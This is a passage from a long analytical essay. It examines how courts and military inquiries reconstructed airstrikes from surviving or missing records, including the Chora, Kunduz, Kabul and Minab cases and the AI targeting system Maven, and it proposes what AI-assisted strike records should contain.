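Article 38 of the Convention requires states to give the Court everything it needs to establish the facts. The Court normally expects the person who makes an allegation to prove it, but it relaxes this rule when only the state has the relevant information. If an applicant presents a credible initial case and the state withholds crucial documents, the state must either show why those documents could not support the allegation or give a convincing account of what happened. Turkey did neither. The Court found a breach of Article 38 and inferred from the government's silence that the log was crucial evidence.

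The court found that the Turkish air force had bombed the villages, in violation of the right to life. It relied only partly on the inference from the missing log. Several eyewitnesses had described the aircraft, two prosecutors had already concluded that aircraft were responsible, and a gendarmerie captain had referred to "the aerial bombing" of Kuşkonar in a 1997 letter. Under *Benzer*, judges may therefore count a withheld record against a state when other evidence supports the same conclusion, but the state does not automatically lose.

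The Court also found that the investigation violated Article 2. Nobody had questioned any member of the military. The military prosecutor had not asked to see the flight logs and had relied on the answer of the air force, whose members were the suspects. The military authorities' attempts to keep their file from the families were serious enough on their own to breach the duty to investigate.

The European Court of Human Rights called for a new criminal investigation that would use the log to identify those responsible, according to its registry's summary. The court awarded applicants between €15,000 and €250,000 each.

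The investigators asked the air force what its records contained when they should have read the records themselves. A prosecutor who had to rely on the air force's answers in 2006 could not discover that they were false. The log came to light only because a civilian agency could supply a copy, which is a practical reason to keep a copy outside the unit that carried out the attack.

#### General denials: the missile strike on Gori

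The European Court of Human Rights' *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025) is close to *Benzer* but does not extend it. The case concerned a missile that hit the Georgian town of Gori on 12 August 2008, killing the Dutch photojournalist Stan Storimans and injuring two colleagues. A Dutch mission concluded from photographs that the missile was an Iskander, a type only Russia had. Russia replied that the evidence was insufficient, its president blamed Georgian forces, and its investigators took no meaningful steps.

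The Court found that Russia had violated the duty to investigate by offering only general denials and requests for more evidence, despite the seriousness of the allegation and the Dutch findings. It did not rule on withheld records or decide whether Russia had unlawfully killed Storimans. The strike happened during the five days of fighting over which Russia had no jurisdiction, so the judges could examine only the investigation. The *Benzer* approach therefore depends on jurisdiction. Even if a state has the only records of a launch, the Court cannot use that state's silence to find an unlawful killing when it has no power to examine the killing itself.

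### Records never made: the compound at Chora

On 16 June 2007 a large Taliban force attacked the Chora valley in southern Afghanistan and threatened to overrun Dutch and Afghan positions. That evening the commander of the Dutch-led task force decided to stay and defend the valley with "all necessary means". The next morning, after the fighting had eased, F-16s bombed several *qualas* (walled residential compounds). They struck compound 4131 at 3.10, 3.32 and 3.43 a.m. According to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*, 18 people from four families died there.

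Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state over an attack on a compound. Bamnios, in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, reproduces an unofficial English translation of the judgment of 23 November 2022. The controller who cleared the attack described the compound in a report as an "enemy firing position" and gave the source as "own troops in front". The controller had also made a "positive identification", but this meant only that the compound in the pilot's sights was the one already on the target list, not that anyone had checked whether fighters were using it.

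The state relied on four events from the previous day. The district court of The Hague noted in the Dutch text of its judgment which of the later ones soldiers had logged (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022).

| Time on 16 June | Event | In a log? | Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.58 a.m. | Staff marked enemy units near the compound on a map | Yes, the communications log had related entries | Relevant, but about 20 hours before the bombing, and the exact position was unclear |
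| About noon | A platoon about 300 metres north of the compound reported fire from the south or south-west, from about 300 metres away | No | Relevant, but about 15 hours before the bombing, and it did not prove that the fire came from the compound |
| Just before 5 p.m. | The platoon came under mortar fire from about 800 metres west of the compound | Yes | Could not support treating the compound as a target |
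| About 5.30 p.m. | An aircraft fired on suspected fighters about 400 metres east of the compound | No | Could not support treating the compound as a target |

The court accepted that the noon contact had happened, even though nobody had logged it. A log with a precise location might have helped to establish whether the shots came from inside the compound, but it would not have solved the main problem, which was that the Taliban were moving past the compound towards the Dutch base and both contacts near the compound were too old to justify bombing a home in the middle of the night. The court also found no evidence that anyone had verified the assumption that fighters were using the compound.

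The state conceded that it would have needed more recent information. It argued that intelligence about Taliban commanders in the compound had probably existed, but that not all communications and intelligence had been recorded. The court rejected this as too vague, since the state did not say that anyone had established that the intelligence existed and could not connect it to a particular time. Nor did the state claim that it had to keep the details secret to protect its informants.

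Records of the warnings to civilians were also incomplete. The Dutch had told local authorities that people should move east of a line on the military map, and a tribal leader reported that civilians had left. The exact wording of the warnings no longer survives, and the compound lay on the line. The court said it was unclear whether the warnings had applied to the compound.

#### Who had to prove what

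The court applied the reasonable commander test and acknowledged the extreme pressure on the task force. But it required the state to explain as precisely as possible why the commander considered the residential compound a military target, because Dutch forces had bombed it deliberately, some hours after the fighting had subsided. The claimants had met their initial obligation by asserting that the Taliban were not operating from the compound and that there was too little reason to treat it as a target. The state could not adequately explain the decision, so the court assumed that the commander had lacked sufficient grounds. It ruled the bombing unlawful and ordered compensation.

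The families won because the state failed to rebut their claim. The court did not find that the compound was in fact not a military target or that the commander had lacked the information he needed, and it expressed no view on whether the attack was a war crime. It rejected the families' separate claim under Article 2, finding that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction under the Convention, so *Chora* is not a ruling on the duty to investigate.

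The state did not appeal, so the judgment stands, but no higher court has reviewed its reasoning. In *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2023), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the minister said the decision not to appeal followed a complex but careful assessment. Just Security reports that she also said the state could provide no further information after 15 years and that the military was working to improve its mission archives.

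#### Was the burden too heavy?

Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law who has advised the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) that the ruling places a heavy burden on states to record and preserve information in war. The court had reasoned that the state should have anticipated that it might need evidence, because the claimants gave notice within five years. In Zwanenburg's view, this does not settle what information soldiers must, and reasonably can, record at the time. He also thought that the court's reasoning was really about precautions, although the court found a breach of distinction.

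Some Dutch military personnel complained that judges were applying hindsight to decisions made under pressure. Just Security replied that victims can exercise their right to a remedy only if the military documents its decisions and keeps the records, and that nobody can assume an armed force obeyed the law.

Zwanenburg is right that the judgment does not list the records required. His objection is strongest for the platoon under fire at noon, whose soldiers had more urgent tasks than keeping a log. It is weaker for the decision to bomb a particular house hours after the fighting had eased. The state needed to be able to say what information it had about the target, where that information came from and roughly when it arrived, though it did not need a full record of the battle.

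### What the rulings could mean for a missing AI log

None of these courts dealt with software that nominates targets, so any conclusion about a missing AI log is an inference. That inference is stronger the more closely the circumstances resemble those of the decided cases.

Suppose the vision model's log is missing in the invented warehouse case. If the analyst saved the video and wrote down why she believed the lorry carried rockets, investigators could still examine the basis for the attack. The missing log might then matter little, just as the Chora court accepted the noon contact without a log. But if her note contains only "system nomination confirmed", the state would have a conclusion without the facts behind it, much as the Dutch state had the words "enemy firing position" but could not explain them.

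On the reasoning in *Chora*, a state probably could not satisfy a court by saying only that its software had nominated the building. The judges wanted to know what circumstances justified treating a home as a military target, and a nomination is itself a claim that needs such support. An analyst's check that the coordinates matched the nomination would add little, because it would confirm the building's location but not its use, as the controller's "positive identification" did for the compound.

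The age of the information would matter too. *Chora* does not set a time limit, and rockets in a warehouse are likely to stay in place longer than fighters moving along a river. Still, a force that attacks a building that has been in a target bank for weeks would need evidence that someone had rechecked it. If the system overwrites the old entry whenever it refreshes its data, the state may be unable to prove what the commander saw.

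*Jaloud* suggests that if a log disappeared, a state could not safely argue before the European Court of Human Rights that the log would have revealed nothing. The Court found the careless handling of the bullet fragments in that case unacceptable, whatever they might have shown. The state's position would be worst if the log had been the only way to identify who set the model's confidence threshold, or if staff let it expire after receiving a complaint.

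If a state withheld the log, *Benzer* would allow the Court to draw an inference against it, but the applicants would first need a credible case. The Turkish villagers in *Benzer* could describe the aircraft they saw, whereas a family cannot see the software that helped to select a building and may never learn that the military used any. The family would have to rely on evidence that the strike hit a home, which might be enough to oblige the state to explain why it chose that target. If the state falsely denied using AI, the denial would be especially damaging if a supplier or an allied force later produced a copy of the log.

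Zwanenburg's concern about feasibility applies less to software, because a system can record its own output without distracting a soldier. It still applies to conversations between people. If a colleague warned the analyst that the lorry looked like a farm vehicle, a log of the label would not capture the warning, and someone would have to write it down.

In *Chora*, the gap in the evidence made the state liable for compensation, but in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt, the same gap could lead to an acquittal. A force whose log would reveal a crime might therefore prefer paying damages to keeping the log, so civil liability alone is an imperfect incentive to keep records.

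Missing records can hurt an innocent defendant as well. In *Jaloud*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that a proper investigation of the force used is crucial to the defence of any state agent who is prosecuted. An analyst on trial over the warehouse strike might need the log to prove that her screen showed a rocket carrier and no warning that the model's confidence was low.

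## What military inquiries have been able to reconstruct from their own records

The judges in *Hanan* and *Jaloud* worked from files that soldiers and military police had compiled. After most strikes, no court sees the file, and only the armed force's own investigators have access to the recordings, databases and witnesses. How much they can establish depends on who investigates, how soon they start, and what the equipment recorded.

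### How an inquiry runs

The US model has four stages, and a case can stop at any of them.

An inquiry starts with a report, which may come from the unit, a journalist, an aid group or a relative. Staff check whether US forces attacked anything near the reported place at the reported time. They rely on the command's record of its own strikes, so a missing entry or a wrong coordinate can end the inquiry at this stage.

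If there was a strike, staff carry out a civilian harm assessment. They compare the allegation with footage, weapons records and intelligence to decide whether a US operation more likely than not harmed civilians, the test set by a 2023 Pentagon instruction. They can conclude that civilians died without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

In a serious case, a commander can order a command investigation and appoint an officer to interview witnesses, gather documents, and write findings and recommendations, usually under Army Regulation 15-6 or a similar rule of another service. The officer gives the report to that commander, who can approve it, change it or send it back for more work.

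The last stage is referral to military criminal investigators, which US rules require when there is credible information of a war crime. These investigators collect evidence for a trial, while a command investigator mostly looks for causes. Statements taken without the proper legal warnings may be useless in court.

In 2014 Israel's General Staff set up a Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, staffed by officers from outside the chain of command of the unit concerned. They collect material on an incident and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. These officers are further removed from the attack than under the US model, where the command that carried out a strike normally assesses it. But the Military Advocate General also advises the army on the law before it attacks, so the same office may have approved the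 policy in question.

A military inquiry can work fast. Israeli drones killed seven workers of the aid group World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024. Four days later the army announced that an operator had mistaken a bag for a weapon, and it dismissed two officers. But in 2025 Action on Armed Violence reviewed 52 incidents in Gaza and the West Bank that the Israeli military had said it would investigate, and found that 88% had ended without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome.

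### The record that decided earlier inquiries

The inquiry into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how an automatic record can correct witness accounts. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Members of the cruiser's crew had reported an aircraft descending towards the ship, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing steadily. The witnesses were sincere, but the system's display had been right. Without the recording, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, would have had little evidence to set against several consistent accounts.

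#### Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had given US forces the hospital's coordinates. US Central Command, which then ran American operations in Afghanistan, published a redacted report of its investigation in April 2016.

The investigators could follow the error almost minute by minute because they had recordings of the crew's conversations. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. When they entered the coordinates of the intended target, a building that the Taliban had seized, their sensors pointed to an open field. They then looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had received from the ground, which was the hospital.

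The most telling entry is the radio message the crew sent headquarters about a minute before firing, which gave the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. Software can easily check coordinates against a list, and a log of the check would show whether anyone had run it.

Central Command disciplined 16 people and concluded that there had been no war crime, since nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The charity rejected that reasoning and asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

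#### Hawija, 2015

Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The explosives stored there blew up and destroyed much of the neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its part until 2019. In January 2025, an independent commission under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager criticised the Netherlands for relying too heavily on American intelligence and said that parliament had received incorrect information.

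The planners' estimate of civilian harm did not account for the explosives in the building, and the Dutch had no good information of their own on how much was there. So the documents could show what the pilots' superiors had been told, but the data behind the estimate belonged to an ally.

The commission also worked without the F-16 video, which the defence ministry believed was lost. Later in 2025, after the commission had finished its years-long inquiry, the ministry found the video, which had been in its possession all along. Preserved footage is of limited use unless someone keeps an index of where it is.

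#### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Operators had watched his white Toyota for about eight hours, but they misread the footage and believed the car was carrying explosives. Officials defended the strike until *The New York Times* showed, partly with security-camera film from Ahmadi's office, that he had been loading containers of water. Central Command then admitted a mistake.

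Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Central Command's investigation file, which the newspaper obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2023, shows that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within about three hours that children were among the dead. Public statements at the time left this out and said that the military was still looking into the reports. The file therefore contained a fair account of the result before the Pentagon gave one, but the military needed outside evidence to understand that the target itself was wrong.

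#### British special forces in Afghanistan

A public inquiry under Lord Justice Haddon-Cave is examining whether British special forces unlawfully killed Afghans during night raids between 2010 and 2013. In 2016, military police wanted to copy the contents of a computer server at the special forces' headquarters for their own investigation. Before they could, someone working for the headquarters permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from it. The inquiry has therefore also had to ask what was on the server.

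Officers at headquarters noticed as early as 2011 that some raid reports listed more people killed than weapons found. No single report proved anything, since each gave its own explanation for the deaths. The officers became suspicious by comparing the reports. Deleting records is especially damaging to this kind of evidence because it removes the other cases along with the one under investigation.

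### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel army, and stood beside a compound that the IRGC still used. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, an AI decision-support system. Minab is the best-documented case in which such a system reportedly contributed to a large number of civilian deaths, although the main document, the Pentagon's investigation, is still secret.

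#### How many people died

The most careful counts of the dead are close. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Fifteen of the children were six years old.

Earlier figures were higher. Amnesty International (2026) recorded in March that Iranian authorities gave a total of 168 dead. The judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 schoolchildren dead, but it listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120, which matches the prosecutor's later figure. KEYT, an American television station, cited Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. This conflicts with every other breakdown and probably comes from mistaking the total for the number of children. A UN communication in July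 still gave at least 168 dead, without treating the number as final.

The uncertainty is much smaller than after the 2009 tanker strike in *Hanan*, because a school has a register and the authorities published pictures of 119 of the children within a week.

#### The American investigation

The US military had evidence almost at once that the school's site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, after two phases of review, there were signs that US forces had struck the school by accident and that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame, according to KEYT's sources. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation that would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, Michigan Public (2026) reported. President Trump publicly blamed Iran at first,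 then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, a claim for which no official offered evidence.

The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. An official told KEYT's reporters that the report was delayed because more investigation was needed into failures that went back years and involved several layers. That may be true, but US procedure also gives the command under investigation control over the result at this stage.

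Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (see also Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

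#### What the unreleased review reportedly found

The fullest account of the review comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which drew on people involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the four causes Bloomberg gave: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Its headline mentions only AI.

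EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the strike. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then included the site in its recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

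The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon office that works to prevent and study civilian harm, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to reduce civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

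Other sources give the software a smaller role. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said the compound had probably come from a target list the United States had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

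The two accounts can both be true. If the old list carried the wrong label, Maven could have copied it, ranked the site for the first day, and presented the site as a recommendation to people who assumed that someone had checked it. The original error would then be human, and the software would have made it seem more authoritative. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence in this case, but that it can amplify failures an institution already has.

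In a letter asking the defense secretary how the site had stayed on the lists of verified targets, Senator Tim Kaine cited reports that an analyst had raised concerns about the label as early as 2019 (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder described a missed note that the building was a school, and flaws in MIDB and MARS, the Defense Intelligence Agency's old and new databases of foreign military sites. The school was not hard to find online, where it had a website and years of activity, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed.

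#### What the UN mission found

The UN mission, a group of independent experts chaired by the Bangladeshi lawyer Sara Hossain, had no access to the American records. It wrote to the US government three times and received no answer. It relied on other evidence, including the work of civil society organisations, and reported in September 2026.

The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the IRGC compound next door, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes instead reports the finding as making a civilian object the object of an attack, which is a separate crime. The UN's own statement, reproduced in Global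 Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), refers to launching an indiscriminate attack.

The mission said that US forces aimed at that building without properly verifying what it was, but not that anyone set out to kill children. It judged the failure to be "beyond mere negligence". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its view that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". After the Kunduz hospital attack, by contrast, Central Command took the absence of intent to mean that there was no war crime.

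The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The report does not bind any state. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court uses, and recklessness depends on what people knew. The mission could infer from satellite images and a website that the school was identifiable, but it could not determine whether the 2019 concern appeared on anyone's screen in February.

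#### Which records show the AI's part

No published record shows what role Maven played. Public accounts of it come from anonymous descriptions of the review, reporters' military sources and experts explaining common practice. Early reports disagreed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role unclear, while relaying a report that the school had been on an AI-generated target list. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, but he was giving his own assessment rather than reporting a finding.

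Investigators did ask the question. They examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The same article said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers. To settle what the software did in this case, an investigator would need to know at least:

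- when the school first appeared as a proposed target in Maven, and whether a person or the software put it there;
- which database entry Maven used, how old the entry and the images behind it were, and whether the analyst's concern was attached to it;
- what the reviewers saw on the screen, including any ranking and any sign of the information's age;
- whether a reviewer opened the evidence behind the recommendation, and how long he or she spent on it.

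A system like Maven could log all four automatically. It is not publicly known whether it did, or whether the general had the logs. The reported finding that staff trusted the recommendations too much could rest on logs of quick approvals or on interviews held months later. Interviews are weaker evidence on this point, because planners who expect blame have a reason to say the software misled them.

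#### What Central Command changed

On 26 May Cooper sent his commanders a memo on protecting civilians that applied to every target nomination and strike, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The practical changes came to light in September. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which drew on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. Planners use more public information and have stricter rules for refreshing targets before a strike.

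These changes match the reported causes, which is some evidence that the review identified those causes. One cause remains, because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. A wrong label stays there until a person changes it, and the next system that reads the database will pick it up. The changes could also make February's events harder to check, because the version of Maven that recommended the school no longer exists unless someone kept a copy.

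### AI that nobody mentioned: Barisha and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, describes an attack whose victims had no idea that AI had played a part, whereas people in Minab suspected it from the start. In October 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, while three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. Maven's computer vision detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

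The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the result. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. For almost seven years, outside investigators saw only a decision by people and could not have known to ask for the detection, its confidence score or the video frame. The military's reviewers may have known about Maven's role, but nobody outside can check whether they considered it.

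Shabibi's study focuses mainly on Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven in December 2017, the same month as in Iraq and Syria. Maven's models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The official who led the integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi reports that civilian harm from US strikes there increased after Maven was introduced, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it.

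The second finding is better supported than the first. Which strikes used Maven remains classified, so the study can only compare an earlier period with a later one, not strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. Those changes could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven. The study therefore can't show that AI caused the increase, or whether Maven contributed to any particular death.

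The underlying casualty data have limits too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that between 91 and 167 civilians have died in 37 incidents since 2007, counting those where it judged local reporting to be fair or where US forces confirmed the harm. US forces have confirmed five deaths. Local reports from areas under the armed group al-Shabaab can be wrong, but so can the military's figures. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023) describes how a strike on 1 April 2018 killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a ride on their way to see relatives. US Africa Command acknowledged a year later that it had killed a woman and a child. An assessment had already found this, but it had not reached the command's headquarters.

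That strike took place four months after Maven arrived in Somalia. It is not known whether Maven was involved, and if the strike's file does not record the software used, a new inquiry might not be able to find out.

### The trouble with "mistake"

Most of these inquiries concluded that the strike was a mistake, including those into the Kunduz hospital and Kabul strikes, and US officials have described Minab as an accident. Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, and Azmat Khan, an investigative journalist, criticize this use of the word in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024). Khan had obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of alleged civilian harm, most of them from the air war against the Islamic State. The files repeatedly show the same errors, such as mistaking civilians for fighters or failing to notice that a family was in the building.

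They argue that an error that recurs for years is foreseeable and that those who run the system can reduce it, so calling each case a mistake hides a cause higher up than the crew or analyst. They also argue that the law covers more than the inquiries assume. A war crime normally requires a person to have a guilty state of mind, but a state can breach its duty to take precautions without anyone intending harm. An inquiry that stops once it has ruled out intent does not examine whether the state breached that duty.

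Military lawyers reply that an honest and reasonable error is lawful under the reasonable commander test, and that some errors will happen however good the system is. Many mistakes in a long air campaign don't by themselves show negligence, because such a campaign also involves many strikes. Inquiries also sometimes address wider causes. Said's review of the Kabul strike recommended changes in procedure, and the Minab review reportedly identified staff cuts and old imagery, which no analyst could have fixed on the day.

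Still, Hathaway and Khan have the stronger argument on records, because only reading many files together can establish that analysts often misread such images and that their superiors knew. AI strengthens their argument, since one model or database may inform thousands of decisions and repeat the same error in each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily lead to outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, emphasized what happens after a strike, saying "it's about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards."

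For Minab, investigators would start by checking the other targets of the first day. If the school was on the list because nobody had updated a database entry for years, they would need to find out how many of the other thousand or so entries were equally old. Anyone with the list and the date of each source could do this in an afternoon, but if Maven did not keep those dates with its recommendations, investigators would have to reconstruct them target by target.

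## What should be recorded at each step of an AI-assisted strike

Investigators would need to know the age of each source for every target on the Minab list, but the record of an AI-assisted strike should include other details too. No court has listed what the record should contain, so the list below is an inference from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and from the questions judges asked in cases such as *Chora*.

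| Step | What to record | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Each image, call or report used, who collected it and when | Did the evidence support treating the target as military at the time of the attack? |
| Model | Version, settings, threshold, error rate in tests, and who chose them | Did the force take feasible precautions before anyone looked at this target? |
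| Output | Label, score, lower-ranked labels, other targets considered | What doubts did the force know of, and could it have chosen a less dangerous target? |
| Screen | Text, images and warnings on display, and what the user had to click to find | What did the reviewer know or have reason to know? |
| Review | Who reviewed it, start and end times, what they opened, changed or rejected, and why | Did anyone verify the target? |
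| Civilian harm estimate | Expected deaths and injuries, method, age of the data, assumptions | Was the expected harm excessive? |
| Legal advice | The facts the lawyer received, the advice, any conditions | Did the advice concern the attack that took place? |
| Approval | Who approved it and when, the expected military advantage, reasons, limits | Could a reasonable commander have approved it? |
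| Weapon | Type, fuse, aim point, last look at the target, release time, point of impact | Did the force choose a suitable weapon, and did it hit what the force aimed at? |
| Post-strike assessment | Images, who examined them, casualty count, outside reports | Must the state investigate? |

The record should start long before the commander's decision. Wolf (2025) gives the main legal reason in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. He argues that the duty to verify targets, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, covers every stage of the process, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians. The stages are deciding which class of people or objects the law allows a force to attack, choosing a method and features for sorting them, doing the sorting, and then finding the particular target. Legal writing on AI has mostly applied the duty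 to the person at the screen. In one of Wolf's examples, a force studies a factory carefully and then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they hit a similar building.

If Wolf is right, an engineer who sets a threshold weeks before the attack is already taking a precaution or failing to take one.

All the entries for a strike should share one strike number. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented case to show what happens without such a link. A bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and reviewers need to know which version was running, what its settings were and who approved it. In many firms that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. A military investigator would have the same difficulty if the label were in one database and the approval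 in another.

### Data, model and threshold

The record should show when a sensor or a person collected each source. The date someone last edited the database entry can make an old photograph look new. The record should also identify the newest source available at the time, even if nobody opened it, because the duty to take precautions covers what the force could have checked.

The threshold is the score above which the software presents someone or something as a possible target. In an example Wolf gives with invented figures, anything that has all the features the software looks for is a real target 99 times out of 100. But only half of the real targets have all of them, so a force that acts only on full matches misses the other half. If it also accepts 90% matches, it finds more of its enemies but flags more civilians. A commander has to weigh the additional targets against the risk to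 civilians, and an investigator can't assess that decision without knowing the threshold, who set it, when and why.

It is equally important to record the software's error rate. Wolf's first precaution is to establish how often the software flags someone who is not a target, because the value of every later precaution depends on it. Suppose an improvement halves the errors but takes a month to install. If 200 of every 1,000 people flagged are not targets, the improvement spares 100 of them. If only 10 are not targets, it spares five. The month's delay could be required in the first case but not in the second.

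The model's record should also list the features it uses. Some features make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany membership in an armed group. The reported proxies for Israel's Lavender system included changing phones or addresses often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These do not make anyone a lawful target, so the force needs evidence that they reliably indicate membership where and when the system is used.

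### What the reviewer saw and did

The record should include the labels the model ranked lower. A score of 0.52 for "workshop" means something different if the next label was "school" at 0.47. The record should also include other possible targets, because Additional Protocol I requires a force that can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

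The record should also include searches that found nothing, because people who rely on software sometimes fail to act when it gives no alert. If a model searched for civilians and found none, the record should identify the images it searched, because failing to detect anyone under a tin roof is weak evidence that nobody was there.

The record should preserve what the operator's screen showed, because this can differ from what the system held. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a display for a submarine's periscope. It puts a warning over the picture when the software is unsure what kind of ship it has detected. In the example, a harpoon on a fishing boat raises the score for "military". If the log kept only the scores,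 an investigator could not tell whether the operator had been shown the warning. A force can preserve the view without filming the screen by saving the version of the display software and the data that filled it, then rebuilding the view later.

Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch an error. Reviewers can look at some of the same data and ask whether the result seems right, which takes time, training and access to the data. They can also apply a test that the software has not used, such as checking whether anyone has moved into the building. The record should show which of these they did. It should keep both rejected and accepted suggestions, because people can also be wrong to overrule a machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* were when they judged that the airliner was descending.

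### The estimate, the advice and the approval

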